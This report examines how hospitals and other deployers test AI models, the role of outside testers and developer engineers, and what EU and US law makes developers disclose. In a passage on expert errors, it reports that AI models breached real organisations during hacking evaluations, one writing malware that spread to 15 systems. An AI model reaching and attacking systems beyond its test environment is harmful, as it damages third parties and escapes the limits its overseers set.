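Paige Nong and her colleagues analysed the 2023 survey that Bielick and colleagues cited, in which 61% of hospitals had checked for accuracy and 44% for bias. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate the models.

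A later federal brief gives much higher figures, mostly because it counts differently. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy in 2024 and 74% for bias. The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on local data, and the 82% includes every hospital that had evaluated any of them. Nong's figures are close to the shares of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models.

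| Type of evaluation | 2023, all or most models | 2024, all or most models | 2023, any model | 2024, any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring after installation | Not asked | 58% | Not asked | 79% |

Hospitals therefore tested more of their models in 2024, but the share that tested at least one barely changed. The stricter measure is more useful for patients, because a hospital that had tested only two of its ten models would still count towards the 82% that tested at least one, and the other eight could be wrong without anyone knowing.

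In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. In total, 18% did not report an accuracy evaluation, which suggests that only about 3% said they had done none. This uncertainty is surprising because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT. At some of these hospitals, a committee may have tested the models without the respondent knowing.

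*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large jump in one year may partly reflect a change in how people answered the survey. But a hospital that doesn't know who made a model will struggle to find its documentation.

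These are also hospitals' own reports, and nobody checked them. The survey had no questions about how many patients a hospital had used in a test, what it found or whether it changed anything. A hospital could also count a test on data from elsewhere in its health system, even though the Epic sepsis model performed differently from one hospital to another. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that nonrespondents tended to be smaller and more rural and were less likely to belong to a system. Both research teams adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for anything they had not measured, such as how well a hospital was run.

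*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals had a large language model built into their patient record system in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to have one within a year. The survey had no question about whether hospitals had tested these models, so the researchers looked at how the same hospitals handled predictive models.

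Everson and colleagues counted how many of the three types of evaluation each hospital carried out for most or all of its predictive models. Generative AI was most common among hospitals that did one type (61%), less common among those that did all three (40%), and least common among those that did none (28%). They suggest that the most thorough testers were more cautious and waited for better evidence. The hospitals that did no evaluation may have lacked the staff to install anything new.

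By these figures, about 23% of the hospitals that used both kinds of AI did none of the three evaluations for most of their predictive models. It seems unlikely that they tested their language models more carefully, because language models are harder to test. A summary of a patient's notes can go wrong in many more ways than a sepsis alert, which is either right or wrong about the patient.

Adoption also varied widely with the supplier of a hospital's record system. Among Epic's customers, 49% already used generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle's. Everson and colleagues conclude that the supplier and the money available may drive adoption more than a hospital's ability to test. If so, many deployers will receive AI as an update to software they already have, and may never separately decide whether they can use it safely.

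### Deployers with few resources

The appendix to the federal brief shows which hospitals did the least testing in 2024. It doesn't specify whether the evaluation figures refer to all or most models, but they are consistent with the national totals if they do.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Evaluated accuracy | Evaluated bias | Monitored after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
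| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Owned by state or local government | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

The gap between independent hospitals and those in a system is much wider than the gap between small and large hospitals. This suggests that a small organisation can do quite well if it belongs to a larger one that shares staff or test results. The comparison doesn't prove this, because independent hospitals also differ in other ways, including which supplier they use.

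The gap is also growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of system members that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, it went from 44% to 41%, a change small enough to be chance, so they don't seem to have shared in the national improvement. Government-owned hospitals, which most resemble the benefits office, also made no progress, going from 55% to 53%.

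But hospitals that do little testing are also less likely to use predictive AI. About 22% of all independent hospitals used it without evaluating most of their models for accuracy, compared with about 21% of system members. Many independent hospitals avoid the risk by not using the technology, but they also miss whatever benefits it has. They may lose the option of not using it if suppliers build AI into the software they already have.

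One result in the appendix gives reason for caution about all such figures. For-profit hospitals reported the most testing, with 83% evaluating accuracy, 83% evaluating bias and 81% monitoring their models. These rates may be so similar because a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. The survey counts each hospital separately, so a decision made at one head office can be counted dozens of times.

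There is even less evidence from poorer countries, and it is about economic growth. Khan (2021), in *Absorptive capacities and economic growth in low and middle income economies*, applied Cohen and Levinthal's idea to 82 countries between 2005 and 2019. He argues that research spending is a poor measure of absorptive capacity in these countries because firms there rarely have a research budget. In his results, specialised skills and better infrastructure, finance and public policy were associated with faster growth, but research spending was not. He had to estimate many missing figures, so the results are uncertain, but they are a reminder that an office without reliable electricity or internet access has more basic problems than reading a system card.

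Economists disagree about whether those who start far behind tend to catch up. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel write that a country far behind the leaders advances more each time it adopts a modern technology, but also needs more skilled workers to adopt it. They warn that when absorptive capacity (the ability to use outside knowledge) is very low, more outside knowledge may not give anyone a stronger reason to build that capacity. If the same is true of deployers, longer system cards might not persuade the least prepared to learn how to read them.

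Aghion and Jaravel therefore think that governments should help laggards directly, for instance through education. They cite evidence from American states that spending on research education did more for growth in the most productive states, while an emphasis on two-year colleges did more in states further behind. The equivalent for a benefits office might be a short practical course in which caseworkers and engineers write 59 test questions and check the answers together.

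## What expert support adds and where it fails

A course would help the office's staff learn to test, but hiring someone who already knows how would be quicker. No study seems to have compared written guidance with expert help for organisations using frontier AI models. The best comparisons come from factories and doctors' practices, where some organisations got only advice or technology and others also got people to help them use it.

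### Factories and doctors' practices

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile firms in India. Random selection mattered because profitable firms may find it easier to adopt good practices. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, describes 17 firms with 28 plants in its summary, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. The firms were large but badly organised, and 19% of the factory workforce spent its time finding and mending defects in cloth.

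Consultants first spent about 15 days at every plant over a month. They set up ways to measure output and quality, then gave each plant a detailed analysis with recommendations. Six of the firms got only this diagnosis and, later, a little advice. At the other 11 firms, the consultants also worked in each plant for about 15 days a month over four months. They helped staff introduce practices from a list of 38, such as recording defects by type and reviewing the records daily.

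Productivity at the 11 firms rose by about 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated that each plant gained $325,000 a year in profit. J-PAL reports that defects fell by roughly half, while Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, puts the drop at about a third. Innovation Growth Lab also reports that firms given only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings.

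Those firms received much better advice in writing than any model card could give the benefits office, because it came from people who had spent 15 days in the plant. They still did not make the harder changes. The researchers tentatively suggest that firms had not modernised earlier because owners had never heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. Owners can learn about a new practice from a report, but an owner who doubts its value may need to see it work in his own factory.

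The trial has limits as evidence about AI. It covered only 17 firms. The fully supported plants also got about five times as much of the consultants' time, so the trial can't separate the effect of hands-on teaching from that of extra attention. And the consultants could rely on 38 practices that were already standard in factories in the United States, Europe and Japan, while no set of practices for chatbots has a comparable record.

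Small medical practices are closer to the benefits office's situation. *Small Physician Practices In New York Needed Sustained Help To Realize Gains* (Ryan, Bishop and colleagues, 2013) examined a city programme that subsidised electronic patient records in poor neighbourhoods and sent staff to help doctors use them. It used insurance claims to check whether patients got the care they should, such as cancer screening.

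Medical Xpress' *Electronic health records with technical assistance can improve patient care in New York City* (2013) reports that care improved on some measures, including breast cancer screening and urine tests for patients with diabetes, but only after practices had used electronic health records for at least nine months and received eight or more visits from the programme's staff. Practices with little or no help did not improve significantly, even after as long as two years.

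The effect was modest. According to HealthExec's *Small practices need help to improve outcomes with EHRs*, the study covered 360 doctors and other providers, and even those who had several visits generally showed no improvement in overall quality within two years. Nobody assigned the visits at random, so Ryan and colleagues reported associations. A practice that arranged eight visits may have been more eager to improve than one that arranged two. Or it may have been struggling more, in which case the study would understate the benefit. One of the researchers was also an executive director of the programme.

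In another analysis, of 143 practices in the same programme, technical help was associated with better care on four measures that carried no bonus, but not on four heart-related measures that did. The bonuses were associated with better care on the measures they rewarded and worse care on the others. Similarly, if an office paid an adviser according to the chatbot's score on one test, the chatbot could improve on that test and get worse at other tasks.

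*Implementation strategies for large scale quality improvement initiatives in primary care settings* reports that medical practices and researchers in Virginia valued visits from coaches and conversations with expert physicians. The practices made less use of remote coaching and web-based tools, and some reported that the programme had made no difference to them.

### Singapore's pairing of deployers and testers

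The largest organised attempt to give AI deployers expert help with testing began in Singapore in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a government agency, matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, according to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). The deployers included banks, hospitals and an airport, and about half of the 33 organisations came from outside Singapore. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use. A person checked or acted on the output in 12, and only five served the public directly.

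The testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to look for offensive or dangerous content in public-facing applications. They mostly built questions for each application, and in 13 of the 17 cases they had trouble finding or producing realistic questions. The firm that tested a public health assistant concluded that fixed test sets cannot capture how such an application works in context, according to AI Verify Foundation (2025).

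A project at Changi General Hospital shows what an outside tester can contribute. The hospital's application summarised patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up checks. Besides the obvious test of comparing its final output with a doctor's, the testing firm, SoftServe, also checked separately whether the application had extracted the right facts from the reports and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guideline. This makes it easier to find where a mistake began. The benefits office could do the same by checking separately whether its chatbot had understood a claimant's household and whether it had applied the right rule.

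SoftServe could not have done this without the hospital's doctors, who know that a wrong number of polyps can make a colonoscopy summary useless. A standard score may count every fact equally. AI Verify Foundation (2025) lists the difficulty of getting continued help from busy specialists, and warns that an application's design may limit how much anyone can improve it after a test.

The pilot did not measure whether expert support made the applications safer. The organisers chose not to see the test results, so the report gives no count of the faults that testers found or deployers fixed. The pilot also had no comparison group of deployers that tested by themselves. Most of the tests had only a few hundred cases each. If every case passes, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1%, but not one of 0.1%.

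Singapore has since made the pilot a permanent scheme, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, including a legal research tool and a chatbot that gives children emotional support (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). The published case studies can help other deployers decide what to test, but they don't measure how much safer tested applications are than untested ones.

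### Engineers from the developer

Developers have begun to sell hands-on help themselves. On 11 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and which started with more than $4 billion of investment. The company sends "forward deployed engineers" to work inside customers' organisations. OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm, to supply about 150 engineers and other specialists at the start. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, a purchase that would raise the number of engineers to hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

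A typical project begins with a diagnosis, as the Indian trial did. The engineers look for the places where AI could create the most value, and choose a few with the customer's managers. They then design, build, test and install the system, and connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

This kind of help could solve several of the benefits office's problems. An engineer from the developer would put the office's instructions in the right part of the chat template and might know about faults that aren't in the system card. She could also ask a colleague who had trained the model, which the office's own engineers cannot do.

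But strong commercial demand for such engineers is weak evidence that they make AI safer. Companies buy this help mainly to save money or get more work done, and OpenAI's announcement is mostly about value and speed. A bank would soon notice if its new system saved no time, but it might not notice for months if the system gave a few customers harmful advice. Those customers would not have chosen the engineer or paid for her. The announcement gives no failure rates for systems with or without the engineers' help.

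The demand for expert support is better evidence that many customers cannot get full value from a model by reading about it. If documents and a login were enough, OpenAI would have little reason to spend billions of dollars on people. But a customer may also pay for outside engineers because its own are busy.

### Who can get help, and who pays for it

OpenAI has more than one million business customers. If the new company had 500 engineers and each could help four customers a year (both figures are invented), it would reach 2,000 businesses a year, or 0.2% of the total. Tomoro's past customers include the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic, so an office with 10,000 conversations a month is unlikely to be among the first to get help.

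Independent testers cost less, though still a lot for a small office. Many of the Singapore tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, 60 hours of a tester's time would cost $12,000, and the office would have to pay again after a major change. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, one of the testing firms, complains in AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* of "too much headache over the cost and complexity", especially for organisations without AI expertise or large security budgets.

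In the Indian trial, the consultants worked at half price, and they put the normal price at around $250,000. If that was the price for one plant, the estimated extra profit would have repaid it in about nine months. A benefits office earns no profit from giving claimants correct advice, so the same calculation would never justify the expense, even if wrong advice seriously harmed claimants. New York used public funds to pay for its doctors' help for a similar reason. Regional benefits offices could share one tester, who would prepare the common questions once and spend a few days at each office on local questions.

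Sharing would also help with timing. The Singapore tests usually lasted two to four weeks, while the New York doctors needed months of repeated visits before anything improved. A tester who leaves after three weeks cannot see what happens when the benefit rules later change or the developer updates the model.

### Dependence and conflicts of interest

An adviser can leave a deployer with a good system that nobody there understands. Suppose an outside engineer adds a sentence to the instructions to stop the chatbot from misreading shared custody. If she does not record why, one of the office's engineers may delete the sentence six months later to shorten the instructions. The office can reduce this risk by having its own engineers make the changes while the adviser watches, and by keeping every test question. This takes longer, and an adviser who charges for a finished product has little reason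 to suggest it.

Deployers become even more dependent when the experts are the developer's own engineers. OpenAI's announcement presents its engineers' knowledge of coming models as an advantage, because they can build systems that improve as those models arrive. They may well be able to, but a system built around one company's future products is also harder to move to another company's. The benefits office might do better with a cheaper open-weight model, or with a search page and no chatbot, but an engineer whose employer sells the model is badly placed to recommend either.

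Independent testers have conflicts of interest too. In Singapore's scheme, AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers, but each deployer chooses its tester through commercial discussions. The two then produce the published case study together. AI Verify Foundation explains that testers join partly to validate their own products on a real application. Neither side gains much from publishing an embarrassing result. A tester that wants a second contract may go easy on the deployer, though one that sells further testing has a reason to find many problems.

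In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms, which should help a small office that cannot judge a tester's competence. But accreditation does not change who pays the tester. The office should ask for every test question and answer, including the failures, so that a second tester can repeat the work. Participants in the pilot wanted standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result, which suggests that deployers cannot yet count on consistent results.

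### When experts get it wrong

The pilot's own report contains an error that could mislead a deployer. In a guest article, the co-founder of a testing firm wrote that about 10,000 prompts are enough to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. That many prompts would give only about a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, as with the office's first 10,000 conversations. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts, so an office that trusted the article would run about a ninth of the tests it needed and be far too confident in the result. The correct figure strengthens the article's broader argument that random testing is a poor way to find rare faults.

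Fixing one fault can also introduce another. In 2026 a specialist tested a voice chatbot that plays a patient to train students at a medical school in Singapore. The school's updates made the chatbot harder to trick but also made its handling of two languages less stable. The specialist found this by repeating earlier tests after the updates, which an office in a hurry might not do.

The most serious recent errors happened in tests of how well models can hack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Mistakes in the setup let the models reach those organisations, though a specialist partner also worked on such evaluations. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The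 July attack on Hugging Face also began with a test, in that case by OpenAI.

These people knew far more about AI models than the benefits office does. But their tests were far more dangerous than questions about benefit deadlines, and nobody has published how many such tests ran without trouble, so the incidents do not give an error rate for experts. They do show that a test needs its own safeguards. If the office asked a specialist to test an agent that can send letters and close claims, it should provide a separate copy of the system with invented claimants. Someone other than the specialist should check beforehand that the copy cannot reach the real system.

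### Whether an AI model could replace the expert

An AI assistant is the cheapest adviser the office could find. It can read three system cards in minutes, suggest instructions for the chatbot and write the software for a test. Unlike a human specialist, it is available whenever something goes wrong.

A laboratory experiment gives some reason for caution. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience who attempted a series of biological procedures. About half could use AI models, while the others had only ordinary internet resources. Of those with AI, 5.2% (roughly four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (roughly five) of those without.

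The numbers are too small to rule out an effect of AI. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, although these differences could be due to chance. Both groups worked without a teacher beside them, so the experiment cannot show how many more would have succeeded with one. The results fit what Collins found in laser laboratories, where builders often lacked the tacit knowledge they needed even when they had good written information.

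The models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to exist. An AI model can also help with the benefits office's work much more easily than with laboratory work, because almost all of the office's work happens on a computer. For example, an assistant can inspect a chat template, change it and rerun 1,000 questions, but it can't see how a novice holds a pipette.

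Professional testers already use AI for parts of the job. In the Singapore pilot, one firm had a model write test questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. Another combined people's ideas with a model's to produce many unusual questions for an airport's assistant. Most of the testers also used AI models to judge the answers, and most checked those judgements against people's. This is evidence that AI can make an expert faster, but it is little evidence of how AI would help an office with no expert, because the people in the pilot knew which questions looked unrealistic and which judgements to distrust.

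In mid-2026, OpenAI was still buying companies to get more engineers to support its customers, even though it has a strong commercial reason to let its models do this work. This suggests that the company did not yet expect customers to manage with an AI assistant alone, although customers may also prefer to deal with people or want somebody who can persuade their managers.

The benefits office's main difficulty is telling good advice from bad. An AI assistant may recommend an outdated setting as confidently as a correct one, and if it is the same model as the chatbot, it may share the chatbot's mistakes about the benefit rules. The office could test an assistant by planting ten faults in a copy of its chatbot, such as last year's rules or instructions in the wrong part of the template, and asking the assistant to find them. It could give a human adviser the same test. Either might find all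 ten and still miss a different kind of fault, but the office would have good reason not to rely on one that found only four.

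## What the law requires developers to tell deployers

The benefits office is too small to make a developer answer its questions, but a law could. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, amended in July 2026, has detailed rules on what information developers must pass on. American laws concentrate on informing the public and the government, so deployers in the United States have to get most other information through contracts.

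### What developers owe under the AI Act

The Act calls an organisation that builds a model into its own AI system a "downstream provider", and one that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer". If the benefits office were in the EU and built its chatbot on somebody else's model, it would be both. If it bought a finished chatbot from a software company, it would normally be only a deployer.

The difference matters because the main documentation duty covers only downstream providers. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 53*, has the current wording, including the July 2026 amendments. Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documents to organisations that intend to build the model into an AI system, and to keep them up to date. The documents must give these organisations a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable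 them to meet their own duties under the Act. An office that bought a finished chatbot would have no right to these documents.

The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, are:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system that can use it
- the usage policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
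- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, instructions and tools needed to build the model into a system
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the developer selected it

The list in Annex XII does not include test results, error rates or known failures. The developer must record its testing process and results, but only has to share them with the AI Office (the EU body that supervises these models) and national authorities, on request. The list is only a minimum, so the general duty to explain a model's limitations may well require more, but the Act does not specify how much detail is enough.

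Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which are mainly the largest ones. Chae and colleagues put the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations during training. An office that chose a smaller open-weight model to save money might therefore have the weakest legal right to information about it.

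A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. Under the Code, published in Italy as the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), regulators must request the items meant for them and explain why they need them, for example to check a high-risk system that someone else built on the model. A regulator investigating the office's chatbot could therefore see test details that the office had never seen. Companies that sign the Code's transparency chapter also promise to answer downstream providers' requests for other necessary information, normally within 14 days, which is useful if the office knows what to ask.

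These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### What the benefits office would still lack

The Act places much heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Arthur Cox lists access to essential services as a high-risk area, and this area covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. A chatbot that works out whether a particular claimant qualifies is probably high-risk, while one that only gives opening hours is very unlikely to be. The office's chatbot, which answers general questions about eligibility, is somewhere between the two. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines to help organisations classify such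 cases (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026).

Suppose the chatbot is high-risk and the office built it on a hosted model. The table compares some of the office's duties as a downstream provider with the minimum documents it would receive. The right-hand column, except in the last row, adapts suggestions from Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026).

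| The office's duty | What Annex XII provides | What the office would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | Intended tasks and usage policy | Risks the developer has found, and what it did about them |
| Make the chatbot accurate and secure | Format and maximum size of inputs | Error rates by language and type of question, test settings and known weaknesses |
| Keep automatic logs | How the model connects to other software | Access to logs held on the model provider's servers |
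| Monitor the chatbot after launch | Release date and software versions | Prompt warnings about new faults and updates |
| Let staff oversee the chatbot | Nothing specific | Signs that an answer is likely to be wrong |

Local testing could fill part of this gap. Schnurr accepts that an organisation can test its finished system without the supplier's help, but argues that the supplier's information makes it easier to find the cause of a failure and to notice security weaknesses that testing might miss.

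The office would also have duties as a deployer under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It would have to follow the system's instructions for use, put trained and competent people in charge of oversight, keep logs for at least six months, and tell claimants when the system helps make decisions about them. If the office had reason to think the chatbot was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and inform the authorities. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* adds that public bodies have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

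The office could do some of this, such as informing claimants, without the developer. But an office that builds its own chatbot has to write the instructions for use itself, so it would learn nothing new from them. If it bought a finished high-risk chatbot, the seller would have to supply them.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to systems like this one from 2 August 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* now gives 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

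### Whether the EU documents are too thin

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who are Italian researchers and staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, studied a similar problem in recruitment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* considers a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The paper turns the Act's requirements for such a system into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is whether the organisation has identified events in another company's system that could cause errors in its own. A bank cannot answer that fully if the model's developer changes the model without explaining how.

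Punzi and colleagues argue that the downstream provider is legally responsible for showing that its system complies, but is entitled to only a small part of the evidence. Annex XII covers high-level facts, while the details of training and design go to regulators. Developers can also withhold trade secrets. The Code of Practice mostly keeps this division, and a developer that does not sign it can choose another way to comply.

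The paper's reading of what the law allows developers to leave out is convincing, but it is weaker evidence of what they leave out in practice. The paper does not report what happened when a bank asked a developer for the missing information. Some developers publish far more than Annex XII requires, such as very long system cards. The bank's staff also have an interest in getting more information from suppliers.

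The Commission doesn't seem to have answered the paper directly. The closest thing to an answer is the July 2026 amendment to Article 25, which requires some companies to disclose "known limitations and failure modes". The paper does not account for this amendment in its argument. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on responsibilities between suppliers and their customers among the Commission's plans for 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have published it yet.

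### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a short report with each new model. The report must include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, supported languages and a way to contact the developer. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Chae and colleagues put the law's threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations during training, ten times the EU figure.

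A deployer can read these reports, but they mainly serve the public and the state. The benefits office would learn that a model supports Spanish, but not how often it gives a wrong deadline in Spanish. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that wrongly told thousands of people they had no claim would probably fall well short of that threshold.

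New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same purpose. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Federal purchasing rules do more for deployers because the government is the customer. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies buying a large language model to obtain a usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. The aim was to check that models met the administration's standards of truthfulness and political neutrality, so the documents may contain little about other faults. The instruction doesn't cover state or local offices, which have to negotiate for themselves. The health software rule that ONC is abolishing was unusual in requiring suppliers to tell deployers about a tool's risks and testing.

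### Usage policies and licences

A usage policy is mainly meant to restrict what deployers do, but it gives them some safety information too, since a ban on medical diagnosis is also a warning. Chae and colleagues found usage policies for only 21.2% of 500 popular open-weight models. Of the 500, 61.4% had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, that allow almost any use.

A usage policy may not bind people who download a model. An open-source licence is a one-sided permission, so it works even if the user never agrees to it. But a policy that takes rights away generally needs the user's agreement, and American courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely linked to. A user who never saw the policy has an even stronger defence.

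A model's licence may also contradict its usage policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting what the model is used for, so it conflicts with a separate policy that bans certain uses. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, have permissive licences. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy, but the Qwen model cards do not mention it.

Some developers avoid this conflict by writing the restrictions into a custom licence, which 17.8% of the models had. These licences may still be unenforceable, because they rely on copyright. Copyright requires a human author, and no court has settled whether it protects a model's weights. A developer is also unlikely to discover that a deployer it doesn't know about, such as a benefits office, is breaking the rules. The provider of a hosted model can enforce its terms much more easily, because customers accept them when they open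 an account and the provider can cut off their access.

In the EU, a custom licence that bans some uses may not count as free and open-source. The developer would then lose its exemption and have to supply the Annex XII documents.

### Whether developers should have to help

The AI Act requires more than documents in two situations, both involving high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 25* covers an organisation that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If the benefits office bought a general writing assistant and began using it to assess claims, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider would have to help it comply. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has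 clearly stated that its system must not become high-risk. A sentence in a usage policy might be enough, even if nobody could enforce that policy against the office.

Article 25 also applies if the office builds a high-risk chatbot directly on a model. The office and the model's supplier must then agree in writing on the information, technical access and "other assistance" that the office needs to comply. This duty has no explicit opt-out, and it covers open-weight general-purpose models. But an office that only downloaded the model may have nobody to make an agreement with. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the office about that system.

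If the office used a hosted model through a cloud company, he would have the cloud company collect the information from the developer and pass it on, so that the office would not have to negotiate with every supplier in the chain. But the cloud company would have to recognise which details mattered, and the middlemen in Collins's laser study failed to pass on what the laser builders needed.

Neither rule requires the developer to train the office's staff or test its chatbot. The office could ask for this help in a contract. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes free contract templates for public bodies that buy AI systems, but suppliers do not have to accept them. Sanchez-Graells warns in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the templates copy the Act's weaknesses into public contracts.

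The best argument for legally requiring developers to help deployers is that developers already have the knowledge and most deployers cannot bargain for it. Punzi and colleagues point out that developers have the technical expertise, testing resources and negotiating power, while downstream providers are legally responsible.

Schnurr gives several reasons to keep the duty narrow. Suppliers that face unclear or excessive demands might refuse to serve high-risk users, including hospitals, where AI could do a lot of good. Vague requests could delay answers to important ones, and disclosing details of security weaknesses could help attackers. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though he alone is responsible for its conclusions.

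The cost depends heavily on the kind of help. If 1% of OpenAI's roughly one million business customers each asked one question a year that took two hours to answer, OpenAI would need 20,000 hours of work, or about 12 full-time staff. If it instead spent 60 hours testing each of those customers' systems, it would need about 350 staff. OpenAI could probably afford to answer the questions, but a volunteer who gives a model away could not.

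Warnings would take even less work, because a developer can send the same message to every customer. Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer has to request, and recommends using both. Unprompted warnings would probably help the benefits office more, since it cannot ask about a fault it has never heard of. Developers of open-weight models could publish warnings for anyone to subscribe to, without knowing who had downloaded the model.

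Some of the help could come from someone other than the developer. The EU runs a helpdesk that answers legal and technical questions about the Act, according to Reed Smith's *Get your AI Act together*. It could help the office decide whether its chatbot is high-risk, but it could not explain why the chatbot misunderstands shared custody. Schnurr also suggests that a trusted third party could examine a developer's confidential test results and assure customers that the results are adequate. This would protect trade secrets and spare the office work it is poorly equipped to do. But the Act does not currently provide for such a review, so the developer and its customers would have to arrange it by contract.
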